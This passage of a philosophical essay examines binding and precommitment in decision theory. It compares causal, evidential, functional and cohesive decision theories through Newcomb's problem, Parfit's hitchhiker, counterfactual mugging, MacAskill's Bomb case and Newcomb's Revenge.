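Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow their theory. Even for these agents, neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending. An evidential agent about to face two transparent boxes will take both, but it ranks a plan to take only one higher. A causal Eve ranks taking only the first hundred pieces above taking them all. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent that expects a future brain scan would rewrite itself for the same reason.

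If the agent can bind itself, then by the theory's own ranking, following the theory gives a result at least as good as following any rival. The agent's first act is to commit to a highest-ranked plan, or to a nearly optimal one if no plan is best, as in Eve's case. A causal agent that installs Son-of-CDT is still following CDT. So by the Binding Principle, neither theory's failure to recommend itself counts against it.

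A theory can recommend itself even when its followers lose a great deal, so self-recommendation is less reassuring than it sounds. In Retro Blackmail, once the researcher has the original code, a causal agent ranks paying the ransom above refusing. CDT then recommends itself, but the agent still loses $100 million. CDT fails to recommend itself only while the agent can still avoid the loss.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

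Meacham compares binding with randomising, which some philosophers have used to defend CDT in a similar way. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city weeks ago, based on a reliable prediction of where the man would be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, CDT favours Damascus, and vice versa, so whichever city he chooses, he will then think the other was better.

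This may just be an odd feature of the man's situation, since he has to go somewhere. The philosopher Reed Richter devised a version in which CDT also makes him behave strangely. The man starts in the desert between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. He is hungry and thirsty, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert after dark. Meacham argues that a causal agent would set off towards one city, become more confident that Death was waiting there, and turn back. The man would wander for four extra hours and then hurry to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction, he could spend those hours in a tavern.

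The man would also do better if he could toss a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee. He would have a 50% chance of survival and would no longer have a reason to change his mind. One could therefore propose a principle excusing any result that arises only for agents who can't randomise.

Meacham finds this implausible. A coin gives the man options he didn't have in the original problem, and it works only if Death, who is otherwise an astonishing predictor, can't predict coin tosses. The man with the coin is in a different and much better situation, so CDT's advice to him doesn't show that its advice to the man without the coin is good. Meacham remarks that omniscience would also be useful, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results for agents who lack it.

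He makes the same objection to the Binding Principle. A problem in which Eve can bind herself differs from one in which she can't, so a theory's good advice in the first doesn't excuse its bad advice in the second.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle, based on "ought" implies "can". If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame any one theory for it. But some theories do avoid these results. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed theories on which an agent that has planned to stop taking pieces of apple should stick to its plan. Meacham's own "cohesive decision theory" recommends whatever the agent would have bound itself to do. Eve's disaster is therefore avoidable even if she can't bind herself, so it counts against the theories that lead her to it.

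Meacham seems right about the principle, but the defence of Eve doesn't depend on it. If the argument about the advisers works, Eve made no mistake, even if binding couldn't have helped her. If that argument fails, the fact that she would have done well with an extra option doesn't repair it. The same is true of a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. Its defence is that taking both boxes was the best act available, and the strength of this defence doesn't depend on whether the predictor examined the agent last week or made her prediction before it was born.

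### Are ideal agents able to bind themselves?

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers a different defence, on which ideal rationality requires the ability to bind oneself. On this view, an agent without the ability isn't ideally rational, so its losses don't count against a theory of ideal rationality. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to this view and attributes it to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they explicitly deny that lacking the ability is a deficiency in rationality.

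Schwarz isn't troubled by Meacham's comparison with randomising, since he says he has already endorsed the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise as well. *Why Be Random?* gives this view limited support. It argues that a randomising device provably helps an agent with a finite memory, even if the agent is ideal in every other way. But the device compensates for that limitation, so the argument doesn't show that an agent without any limitations would need it.

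Schwarz's defence also makes decision theory less useful. Meacham complains that if decision theory applied only to agents who can randomise, it would give no guidance to people like us, who generally can't. The complaint is just as strong if the theory applies only to agents who can bind themselves.

Nor is the ability to bind always an advantage. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, discusses Ahmed's example of Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

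| Agent's choices | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent that makes these choices one after the other knows that it will bet "right", because the predictor is almost always right. It can settle on one box and expect $125. Taking two boxes would then give it only $25, since it would still bet "right" and lose.

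Now suppose the agent can bind itself to both choices at the start. If it expects to take one box, it also expects a one-boxing forecast, so binding itself to two boxes and "wrong" seems $50 better. But if it leans towards two boxes, it expects a two-boxing forecast, and one box with "wrong" seems best. According to the commentary, the only stable state for an agent choosing between complete plans is indecision, which is worth $75 on average. That is $50 less than the agent gets when it cannot bind itself.

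This comparison assumes a version of CDT that selects the best of several stable choices, which the commentary favours. Without that assumption, an unbound agent might settle on two boxes and expect only $25. But if the assumption is right, only causal agents who can bind themselves suffer the $50 loss. If we excuse CDT for losses that binding would prevent, it would be arbitrary to blame it for losses that binding causes.

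### What follows about the later act

Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent who knew about Newcomb's problem before the prediction would bind itself to one-box. When it reached the boxes, it would take only one, but it would be carrying out its earlier decision rather than making a new one. He thinks a rational agent can therefore end up one-boxing, although it can't rationally decide to one-box.

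If he is right about binding, the theories agree only on what to do on Sunday. What a bound agent does on Thursday can't show what an unbound agent should decide.

Many people treat the case for binding as a case for one-boxing. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class reasoned as evidential decision theorists. They argued instead that committing oneself to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be in the box, and many agreed that this supported one-boxing even if both boxes were transparent. This is a good argument for binding oneself early, but by causal reasoning it doesn't support one-boxing for someone already in front of the boxes, because committing can no longer affect what is in them.

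Greene compares decision theory with experimental science. A pharmacist who tests a drug varies the treatment and holds other factors fixed. If we test acts in Newcomb's problem this way, holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxing earns more. But if we test theories, and let the predictor respond to the theory each agent follows, agents earn more with theories that recommend one-boxing. Greene thinks that causal reasoning is compatible with either test, and that the real dispute is over whether to test acts or theories.

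It doesn't matter which test we use on Sunday, because binding changes what the predictor will find. But the tests give different answers on Thursday, and we can't choose between them based on their agreement about Sunday.

The argument from binding to one-boxing needs a further premise, such as that it is rational to do whatever one would rationally have bound oneself to do. The commentary on Ahmed's book rejects premises of this kind. Someone who evaluates a plan imagines controlling all the acts in it, but an agent that can't bind itself controls only its present act. According to the commentary, such an agent has no more direct control over its later choices than a player in a prisoner's dilemma has over the other player's move. A functional agent would answer that its decision procedure also determines the prediction, so it controls more on Thursday than the commentary allows.

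The agreement doesn't vindicate two-boxing either. An unbound causal agent would have paid up to $979,000 on Sunday to prevent itself from taking both boxes on Thursday. Without the Binding Principle, defenders of two-boxing can't dismiss this as bad luck and have to argue that taking both boxes is rational even though the agent would have paid so much to avoid it.

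## Should an agent that never bound itself act as if it had?

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds a traveller in the desert and takes him to town because she believes he will pay her $1,000 there. Once they arrive, she has no way to collect the money, and he never bound himself to pay it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying in the desert would have been as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying about paying.

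In the desert, the traveller had good reason to bind himself. Someone certain to pay gets a lift 99% of the time and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. Someone certain not to pay gets a lift only 1% of the time and loses $990,000 on average. Binding was therefore worth up to $979,010 to a causal or evidential traveller, as much as in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as equivalent, with the rescue in place of the million and the payment in place of the $1,000 left behind. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are framed. Dying in the desert is a vivid image, and cheating a rescuer also seems wrong.

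Once the hitchhiker is in town, he will survive whether or not he pays. Paying would cause him to lose $1,000 and would be evidence of no other loss or gain, so CDT and EDT both imply that he should keep the money. All three theories imply that it would have been better for him to be bound to pay beforehand, but they differ on whether that gives him a reason to pay now.

### Plans that were worth adopting

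David Gauthier holds that a rational person chooses the act that makes his life go as well as possible, but only from among the acts compatible with his commitments. On this view, if the traveller sincerely decided in the desert to pay, he should no longer consider keeping the money.

Edward McClennen calls a similar approach "resolute choice" and contrasts it with "sophisticated" choice. A sophisticated traveller predicts that he won't pay in town, so he rules out "accept the lift and pay" as infeasible and chooses the best remaining plan. A resolute traveller adopts the best plan and then carries it out because he adopted it. He has to give up CDT for any act that his plan covers, so willpower alone isn't enough.

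The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, tests whether a plan can have this kind of authority. The billionaire pays someone $1,000,000 if she intends at midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon, whether or not she then drinks it. Drinking it would make her ill for a day. If the money is worth 100 to her and the illness costs her 10, the payoffs are:

| | Intends at midnight to drink | Doesn't intend to |
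|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 90 | −10 |
| Doesn't drink | 100 | 0 |

In either column, she does better by not drinking. Kavka concludes that a rational person who knows this can't form the intention, so she gets 0. Gauthier rules out only the outcome worth 100. In his view, someone who has sincerely committed herself can no longer consider not drinking, so she drinks and gets 90.

Intending to drink doesn't bind her, so she can still choose either option in the afternoon, and the reasons against drinking are as strong as before. Gauthier's view requires the intention itself to change what is rational for her to do.

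A plan can't give someone a reason to act merely by existing, or people could give themselves reasons to do any foolish thing by planning to do it. Gauthier's view is more plausible because it limits such reasons to plans that were worth adopting. But if the plan's value is what matters, it is hard to see why anybody must actually have made it.

### When nobody made a plan

Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious. She studies him, concludes that he would pay, and takes him to town, where he wakes up and she asks for payment. He never promised or planned to pay, so Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments give him no reason to do so.

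Meacham's cohesive decision theory does give him one. It ranks strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A strategy S has the value

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief and iu for its initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder, like the "if" in the formula that CDT, EDT and FDT share. Filling it with conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and filling it with causal probability gives a causal one. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does whatever that strategy prescribes for its present situation. Meacham describes this as doing what the agent would have bound itself to do if it had been able to.

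An agent can follow the theory without any earlier plan, willpower or foresight. It can still use what it has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. The traveller's best strategy might be to pay only drivers who could read him. He uses his initial beliefs to evaluate this strategy and his current beliefs to apply it.

Meacham considers several interpretations of "initial". Taken literally, ic is the agent's first set of beliefs, but he finds this arbitrary, since one could just as well pick the last. He prefers what he calls "ur-priors", the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Dennis Whitcomb similarly suggests using the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

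The choice between first beliefs and ur-priors matters for an AI system whose developers put a true report about two transparent boxes into its memory before first switching it on. If the system judges strategies by its first beliefs, it is already certain that the million is there. No strategy can make that more likely, so it takes both boxes. If it uses ur-priors instead, the report is evidence like any other. Under the evidential version of the theory, it should then leave the $1,000 behind, as if it had bound itself before it existed.

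An agent may not know what its initial beliefs were, and may have come to value different things since. Meacham therefore offers a second formula:

CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w)]

Here u is the agent's current utility function, and cr(icᵢ) is its current degree of belief that its initial beliefs were icᵢ. The agent evaluates each strategy using each set of beliefs it might have started with and averages the results.

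Some people have objected to Meacham that agents should act on their current beliefs, not the ones they began with. He replies that if this objection assumes that a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility by current beliefs, it begs the question against his theory. He says the theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers. That is fair, but then counterintuitive answers count against it, and Meacham admits that it gives some. Under the cohesive rule, for instance, the alcoholic should go to the bar even though she expects to drink there, because going and staying sober is her best strategy. This would be sound advice if she had really bound herself to stay sober, but acting as if she had is dangerous because she can't rely on herself not to drink.

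Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar position from FDT. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an action, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had. Precommitting takes foresight and often money, and they see no reason why a traveller's survival should depend on either. A traveller who follows FDT pays the driver because he calculates that changing his decision procedure's output to "keep the money" would also change what the driver concluded about him.

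A traveller who follows functional decision theory can have reason to pay without having planned to, but only if the driver's judgement depends on his decision procedure. It does if she questions him and he can foresee what he will do, because his honest answer then depends on that procedure. If she found him unconscious and judged him by his expensive shoes, he has no more reason to pay than a traveller who follows causal decision theory.

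| | He sincerely planned to pay | He woke up in town |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Gauthier and McClennen | Pays | Has no plan to keep |
| Cohesive decision theory | Pays | Pays |
| FDT | Pays | Pays if the driver modelled how he decides |

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) argues that most real predictions are like the one in the expensive-shoes case. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between a mere correlation and a prediction. Suppose a gene influences both the choice and the money, and we gradually make the process connecting them more like an agent making predictions. He argues that at some point a tiny physical change must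 switch FDT's advice.

MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same on both, but the same thing in different notation if its meaning is reversed. One could reply that the physical workings settle more than he allows and that only the labels differ. But a functional agent would need a general account of when two systems run the same procedure before it could tell which of its predictors count as running its own.

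One can avoid the difficulty by combining causal reasoning with a choice of policy, as Barnett does in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. In Barnett's theory, the agent refuses to condition on some of its observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but considers it a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as the traveller does in the desert.

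Having actually made a plan still matters when no plan is best. In Satan's Apple, Eve can always gain by taking one more piece, as long as she eventually stops. Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop but, according to Meacham, doesn't require it. Gauthier's and McClennen's theories require her to stop at a particular piece if she planned to stop there.

### A rational disposition and an irrational act

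Parfit accepted the case for binding but not the case for paying. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself someone who will act irrationally. In his example, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though the man then acts irrationally under its influence.

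Philosophers call this "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks the label is misleading because it suggests that the same act is both rational and irrational. He prefers to say that the disposition is rational and the act isn't. On the view he calls global causal decision theory, we should judge acts, dispositions and kinds of person separately, each by its expected utility. On this view, it is best to be a traveller who pays, even though the right act once in town is to keep the money.

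Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. They would find it odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill answers that the theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. He would also want her to use rules of thumb most of the time, since nobody can do the calculations that these theories require. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to live by, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts.

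In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man being blackmailed over a secret that would ruin him. The blackmailer is very reliable at predicting his behaviour, and paying her $1 would silence her permanently. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, but he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

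Schwarz also distinguishes two measures of success. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better. If we also count how often people are blackmailed, those who would refuse may do better. An engineer building an agent would care about the second measure, but wouldn't necessarily choose FDT. She could instead build a causal agent with different values, such as enough pride to make giving in to blackmail worse for it than ruin. Likewise, a causal traveller who cared enough about keeping his word would pay the driver. Schwarz accepts that the engineer's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

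Schwarz devised another case, in which FDT requires more than the agent could have bound himself to do. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, and if FDT had recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having them. He could never have bound himself in time to affect his father's decision, so a causal agent that asks only what it would have bound itself to do has no reason to make the same choice.

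FDT gives a reason to pay even to a traveller who never prepared and is now deciding with an open mind, but MacAskill's view does not. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who has cultivated the disposition to pay, because he will pay whether or not he calls it rational. Both sides admire the traveller who pays, so much of the dispute can look like a quarrel over the word "rational".

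### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the traveller, who received something for his $1,000, the agent in counterfactual mugging is asked to pay for a benefit it never received. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

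Someone who knew about the game beforehand would want to be someone who pays. If the predictor never errs, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Causal and evidential agents would therefore pay up to $4,950 to bind themselves to paying before the predictor made her prediction. Paying is still the better policy if she sometimes errs, as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers. Once the agent has seen tails, however, paying costs $100 and brings it nothing.

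An updateless functional agent pays. It uses "tails" only to identify which output of its procedure it is setting, and it still gives heads a probability of one half when it evaluates that output. If it conditioned on tails first, it would refuse, even though it regards the prediction as depending on its procedure. Paying therefore requires not conditioning on observations, the same feature that MacDermott and colleagues credit for one-boxing in the transparent problem.

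A resolute agent will pay if it decided to before the toss. If it had never heard of the game, it has no earlier decision to keep, and this is usually true of anyone meeting such a predictor for the first time.

Cohesive agents pay if their initial beliefs gave heads a probability of one half. That seems safe to assume for a coin, but suppose the predictor instead uses a distant digit of pi, paying out if it is even and asking for $100 if it is odd, and the digit is in fact odd. On the usual mathematical definition of probability, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, so ideal initial beliefs already include the answer. Under those beliefs, a policy of paying has an expected value of -$100, not $4,950. But an agent that couldn't calculate the digit beforehand would have given odd and even a probability of one half each, and would have bound itself to pay.

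The rule that people should act as they would have bound themselves to act is incomplete unless it specifies which earlier beliefs they should use. These could be their beliefs a minute before the coin toss, their beliefs in childhood, or those of someone in a state of complete ignorance that nobody has ever been in. In a reply to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski argues that updateless choice is the best policy as judged by the agent's own prior, but acknowledges that this doesn't settle how to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

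An agent that refuses can say that paying would leave it $100 worse off, with no benefit in the actual world to offset the loss. This is harder to answer than the same remark from the traveller, who would probably be dead if he had been certain not to pay.

### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's own test case, the agent's life is at stake instead of $100. The agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right.

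Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left instead, because if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

Judged in advance, taking Left is an excellent policy. Someone certain to take Left saves $100 in return for a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death. For a person who values their life at a trillion dollars, that risk costs a trillionth of a dollar. A causal agent that could bind itself before the predictor ran her simulation would bind itself to Left for the same reason.

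MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows what state the world is in and exactly what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. Taking Left violates it, but so does paying the driver, since the traveller in town also knows the outcome of each act and gains nothing by paying. Anyone who uses the principle against FDT therefore has to accept that the traveller should keep his $1,000.

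Demski replies that MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, although the story also mentions how likely the other outcomes were. He thinks every decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they fare under that whole procedure. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns and the rest pay nothing, while nearly all of those who would take Right pay $100.

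MacAskill finds it implausible to judge acts by an agent's prior beliefs. Suppose he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks his earlier beliefs shouldn't make him order avocado now. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to order whichever he turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example but doesn't help with the bomb case. Choosing by the earlier policy and choosing by current beliefs lead to the same sandwich because no predictor is responding to the order.

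Defenders of FDT also compare the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at fantastic odds and then complains that it was a bad bet. The comparison fits an agent that has bound itself, but it fits an unbound agent less well, because a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, while an unbound agent can still choose the Right box.

A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. Compare an agent that takes Left whatever it sees with one that takes Left only if it is empty:

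| The simulation sees | Policy | Usual result | Result if the predictor errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty Left box | Always Left | Pays nothing | Burns |
| An empty Left box | Right if there is a bomb | Pays nothing | Pays $100 |
| A bomb in Left | Always Left | Pays nothing | Burns |
| A bomb in Left | Right if there is a bomb | Pays $100 | Pays nothing |

If the simulation sees an empty box, avoiding the bomb is never worse, so an updateless agent also pays the $100 and there is no conflict. If the simulation sees a bomb, the conflict is real, but an agent looking at a bomb may then be the simulation. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself has little reason to risk burning so that somebody else can save $100. The commenter concludes that the case counts against updateless choice for human beings, who plausibly have such selfish values, but less so for AI systems, whose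 designers needn't give them those values.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. An agent disposed to take Left will therefore almost never see a bomb. This explains why such agents nearly always keep their $100, but it doesn't show that the one unlucky agent who does see a bomb gains anything by burning.

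*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog essay, adds a case that doesn't involve a rare prediction error. Everybody falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only those who, according to her simulation, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, and she is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg. The essay calls this crazy because he is certainly awake already. It also rejects the reply that he might be the simulation, arguing in part that we can stipulate that simulations aren't conscious.

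This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker, but waking up replaces the lift, a leg replaces the $1,000, and thirty years replace the drive. If the traveller should pay because he would have bound himself to, the sleeper should cut off his leg, as long as being awake is worth slightly more to him than the leg. People who find the first conclusion obvious and the second absurd may be responding to how much worse it is to lose a leg than $1,000, or to the gratitude and promise-keeping that are present only in the traveller's story.

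An agent could adopt a narrower rule and follow the policy it would have bound itself to only if it is now better off than it would have been without that policy. The traveller passes this test because he would probably be dead without the policy, and the sleeper passes too. The agent that sees tails and the agent that sees the bomb both fail. Gauthier's condition that a plan be worth adopting can be read this way. But a predictor can foresee that an agent following this rule won't pay on tails, so the agent will never receive the $10,000 on heads. The agent avoids burning to death but loses $4,950 in expectation each time someone offers it the coin game.

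Nine days after the blog essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposed leaving decision theory as it is and finding the reason to take Left outside it, in something like cooperation with one's past self. The post claims that this leads to the same choices as before while being much less counterintuitive. The advice to pay does become easier to accept, because people already recognise obligations that require sacrifice. But such obligations have limits, and few people would burn to death to save an earlier self $100. The proposal also works best for someone whose past self actually wanted something, whereas the traveller who was unconscious in the desert knows only what he would have wanted if he had been awake.

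## Should an agent bind itself against predictors and rivals it has not yet met?

An agent that expects a predictor to examine it on Monday knows to bind itself on Sunday to taking one box. Most people who hear about Newcomb's problem have not been told that they will ever face it, and if they do, the predictor may have studied them before they find out. Schwarz discusses the suggestion that they should bind themselves now to take one box in any Newcomb problem they may face. He calls this pre-emptive binding and attributes it to Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012).

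### Spohn's early decision

Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should one-box, but he doesn't quite tell anyone to bind themselves. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but the usual defence that the predictor rewards irrationality came to sound self-pitying to him.

His argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. A decision can come long before the act and can have other effects. In his version of the toxin puzzle, a person wins $10,000 if a brain scanner detects at midnight that she has decided to drink the toxin. If she decides only when the glass is in front of her, her decision can't affect the scan, so she shouldn't drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money outweighs a few hours of illness, so under CDT she should decide to drink.

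Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells's tickle defence, which leads to two-boxing, assumes that an unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. Spohn drops the unknown factor and lets the decision cause both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

Spohn still disagrees with evidential decision theorists about the smoking lesion, where he would smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer directly, whether or not the person smoked, a causal agent would have good reason not to have the desire. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like this second case.

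In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the boxes only when they are in front of it, which seems too late to commit in advance. Spohn replies that the agent may have been "committed to one-box all along" and may discover this by deliberating. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, and he thinks they can be committed to a choice in the same way. The predictor would have noticed that the agent was consistently rational. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

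The argument seems weak because it assumes that an agent made the early commitment simply by being rational. By CDT's standards, one-boxing is rational only if the agent decided early enough to affect the prediction. Someone who had no view about Newcomb's problem until today can't assume that she made the right decision years ago.

Spohn also holds that someone who has really decided refuses to reconsider, and that if she expects to decide again later, she hasn't decided yet. Deciding in this sense is very close to binding oneself. The main difference is that binding requires an act, whereas Spohn's agent may find that she was already committed without having done anything. As Schwarz describes the proposal, a person who finds no such commitment in herself can make one now. This would work only against predictors who have not yet studied her.

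### Newcomb's Revenge

The argument for binding in advance is that the agent loses little if it never meets a predictor and probably gains a million dollars if it does. Schwarz objects that this assumes a disposition to one-box makes a difference only in Newcomb's problem. He describes another problem, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the same disposition is a handicap.

The boxes look the same as before, and the agent may again take one or both. This time, a demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take one.

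Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon's forecast concerns a different choice, so leaving the $1,000 behind brings no benefit under any of the three theories. A commenter asked Schwarz whether an agent following functional decision theory could bind itself to one-box in the original problem and two-box in the new one. Schwarz answered that committed one-boxers would do this anyway and would get only $1,000 if the demon predicts them correctly, while two-boxers would get $1,001,000.

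If both the predictor and the demon are right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

| Disposition in the original problem | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

The disposition to one-box gains $979,000 in each original problem and loses $980,000 in each Revenge problem. The loss is $1,000 larger because nobody leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's Revenge. Let p be the proportion of the agent's encounters that are original problems. Binding itself to one-box pays if

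p × $979,000 > (1 − p) × $980,000

which is true if p is above 980/1959, or about 50.03%. The original problem therefore has to make up just over half of these encounters.

The threshold changes if the two problems differ in accuracy or stakes. If the demon is right 60% of the time, a one-boxer loses $200,000 per Revenge problem, and binding is worthwhile if at least about 17% of the encounters are originals. If she is right 99% of the time but has ten million dollars to give away, at least about 91% must be originals.

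Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other. He says nobody can tell which disposition would do better without more information about the world.

### Is Newcomb's Revenge unfair?

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They grant that functional agents do badly there, and that no decision theory does best in every situation. They claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but Newcomb's Revenge is not, because the demon rewards what the agent would do in a different problem.

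Schwarz doesn't see why this makes the demon's problem less fair. The original predictor effectively gives a million dollars to anyone she believes is disposed to one-box, and the demon does the same for anyone she believes is disposed to two-box. Both problems are fair by the looser test that Upsilon's alphabetical prize failed, since only the agent's dispositions affect the outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't defined fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes everyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The functional agent always loses this game and a causal agent may win it, although the outcome depends only on each agent's choice. Intuitively, one should compare the functional agent with a causal agent that plays against a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to turn this idea into a general rule.

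In the original Newcomb problem, the predictor forecast the choice the agent is now making, whereas the demon in Newcomb's Revenge was not trying to predict anything the agent does in that problem. This difference matters for judging which theory gives better advice about the choice at hand, but not for deciding today whether to bind oneself. Someone making that decision will lose the same $980,000 whether or not philosophers call the demon unfair, so she has to count the unfair problems too, as does a causal agent choosing its successor.

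Under FDT, an agent can also take the demon into account, since the prior beliefs it uses to choose a policy can include the chance of meeting her. Her forecast depends on what the agent's procedure would return in the original problem, so a functional agent that expects mostly Revenge problems will take both boxes in the original too. It will do so even when it can see that it is facing the original, where a one-boxer would probably find a million dollars. As in counterfactual mugging, it accepts a loss in the case it meets for the sake of cases it might have met. Schwarz's remark that functional agents are one-boxers is therefore true only if they expect enough original problems.

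### Is trust more common than revenge?

A defender of FDT commenting on Schwarz's post argued that people face versions of Newcomb's problem all the time but hardly ever face Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people for being disposed to take everything. Someone deciding whether to lend money, share a secret or give a stranger a lift will try to judge the other person's character, and people who would honour that trust get more of it.

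Topper makes a similar case. He thinks people reveal some of their intentions through their faces and manner, and points out that poker would otherwise be only about studying the cards. If others can judge trustworthiness slightly better than chance and treat trustworthy people slightly better, people benefit from being trustworthy.

He also simulated populations in which agents that earned more had more offspring. In one experiment, 3,000 agents, half causal and half functional, repeatedly played the transparent Newcomb problem for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 against a predictor that was right 99% of the time. The functional agents took over quickly, even when the population started out entirely causal and functional agents appeared only through random mutation.

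This shows how fast one-boxing can spread where predictors reward it, but not how common such predictors are. None of Topper's three games (Newcomb's problem, a prisoner's dilemma and a number-guessing contest) rewarded a disposition to two-box. If half of the Newcomb rounds had been Revenge rounds with the same prizes, one-boxers would have averaged 5,505 per round and two-boxers 6,000.

Schwarz replied to the commenter by questioning how many everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem. Such cases might be common if people cared only about things like money or pleasure, but people also care about each other, their integrity and reputation, and punishing unfair offers. People with these concerns, like a hitchhiker who cares about keeping his word, don't need FDT or a binding commitment to be trustworthy.

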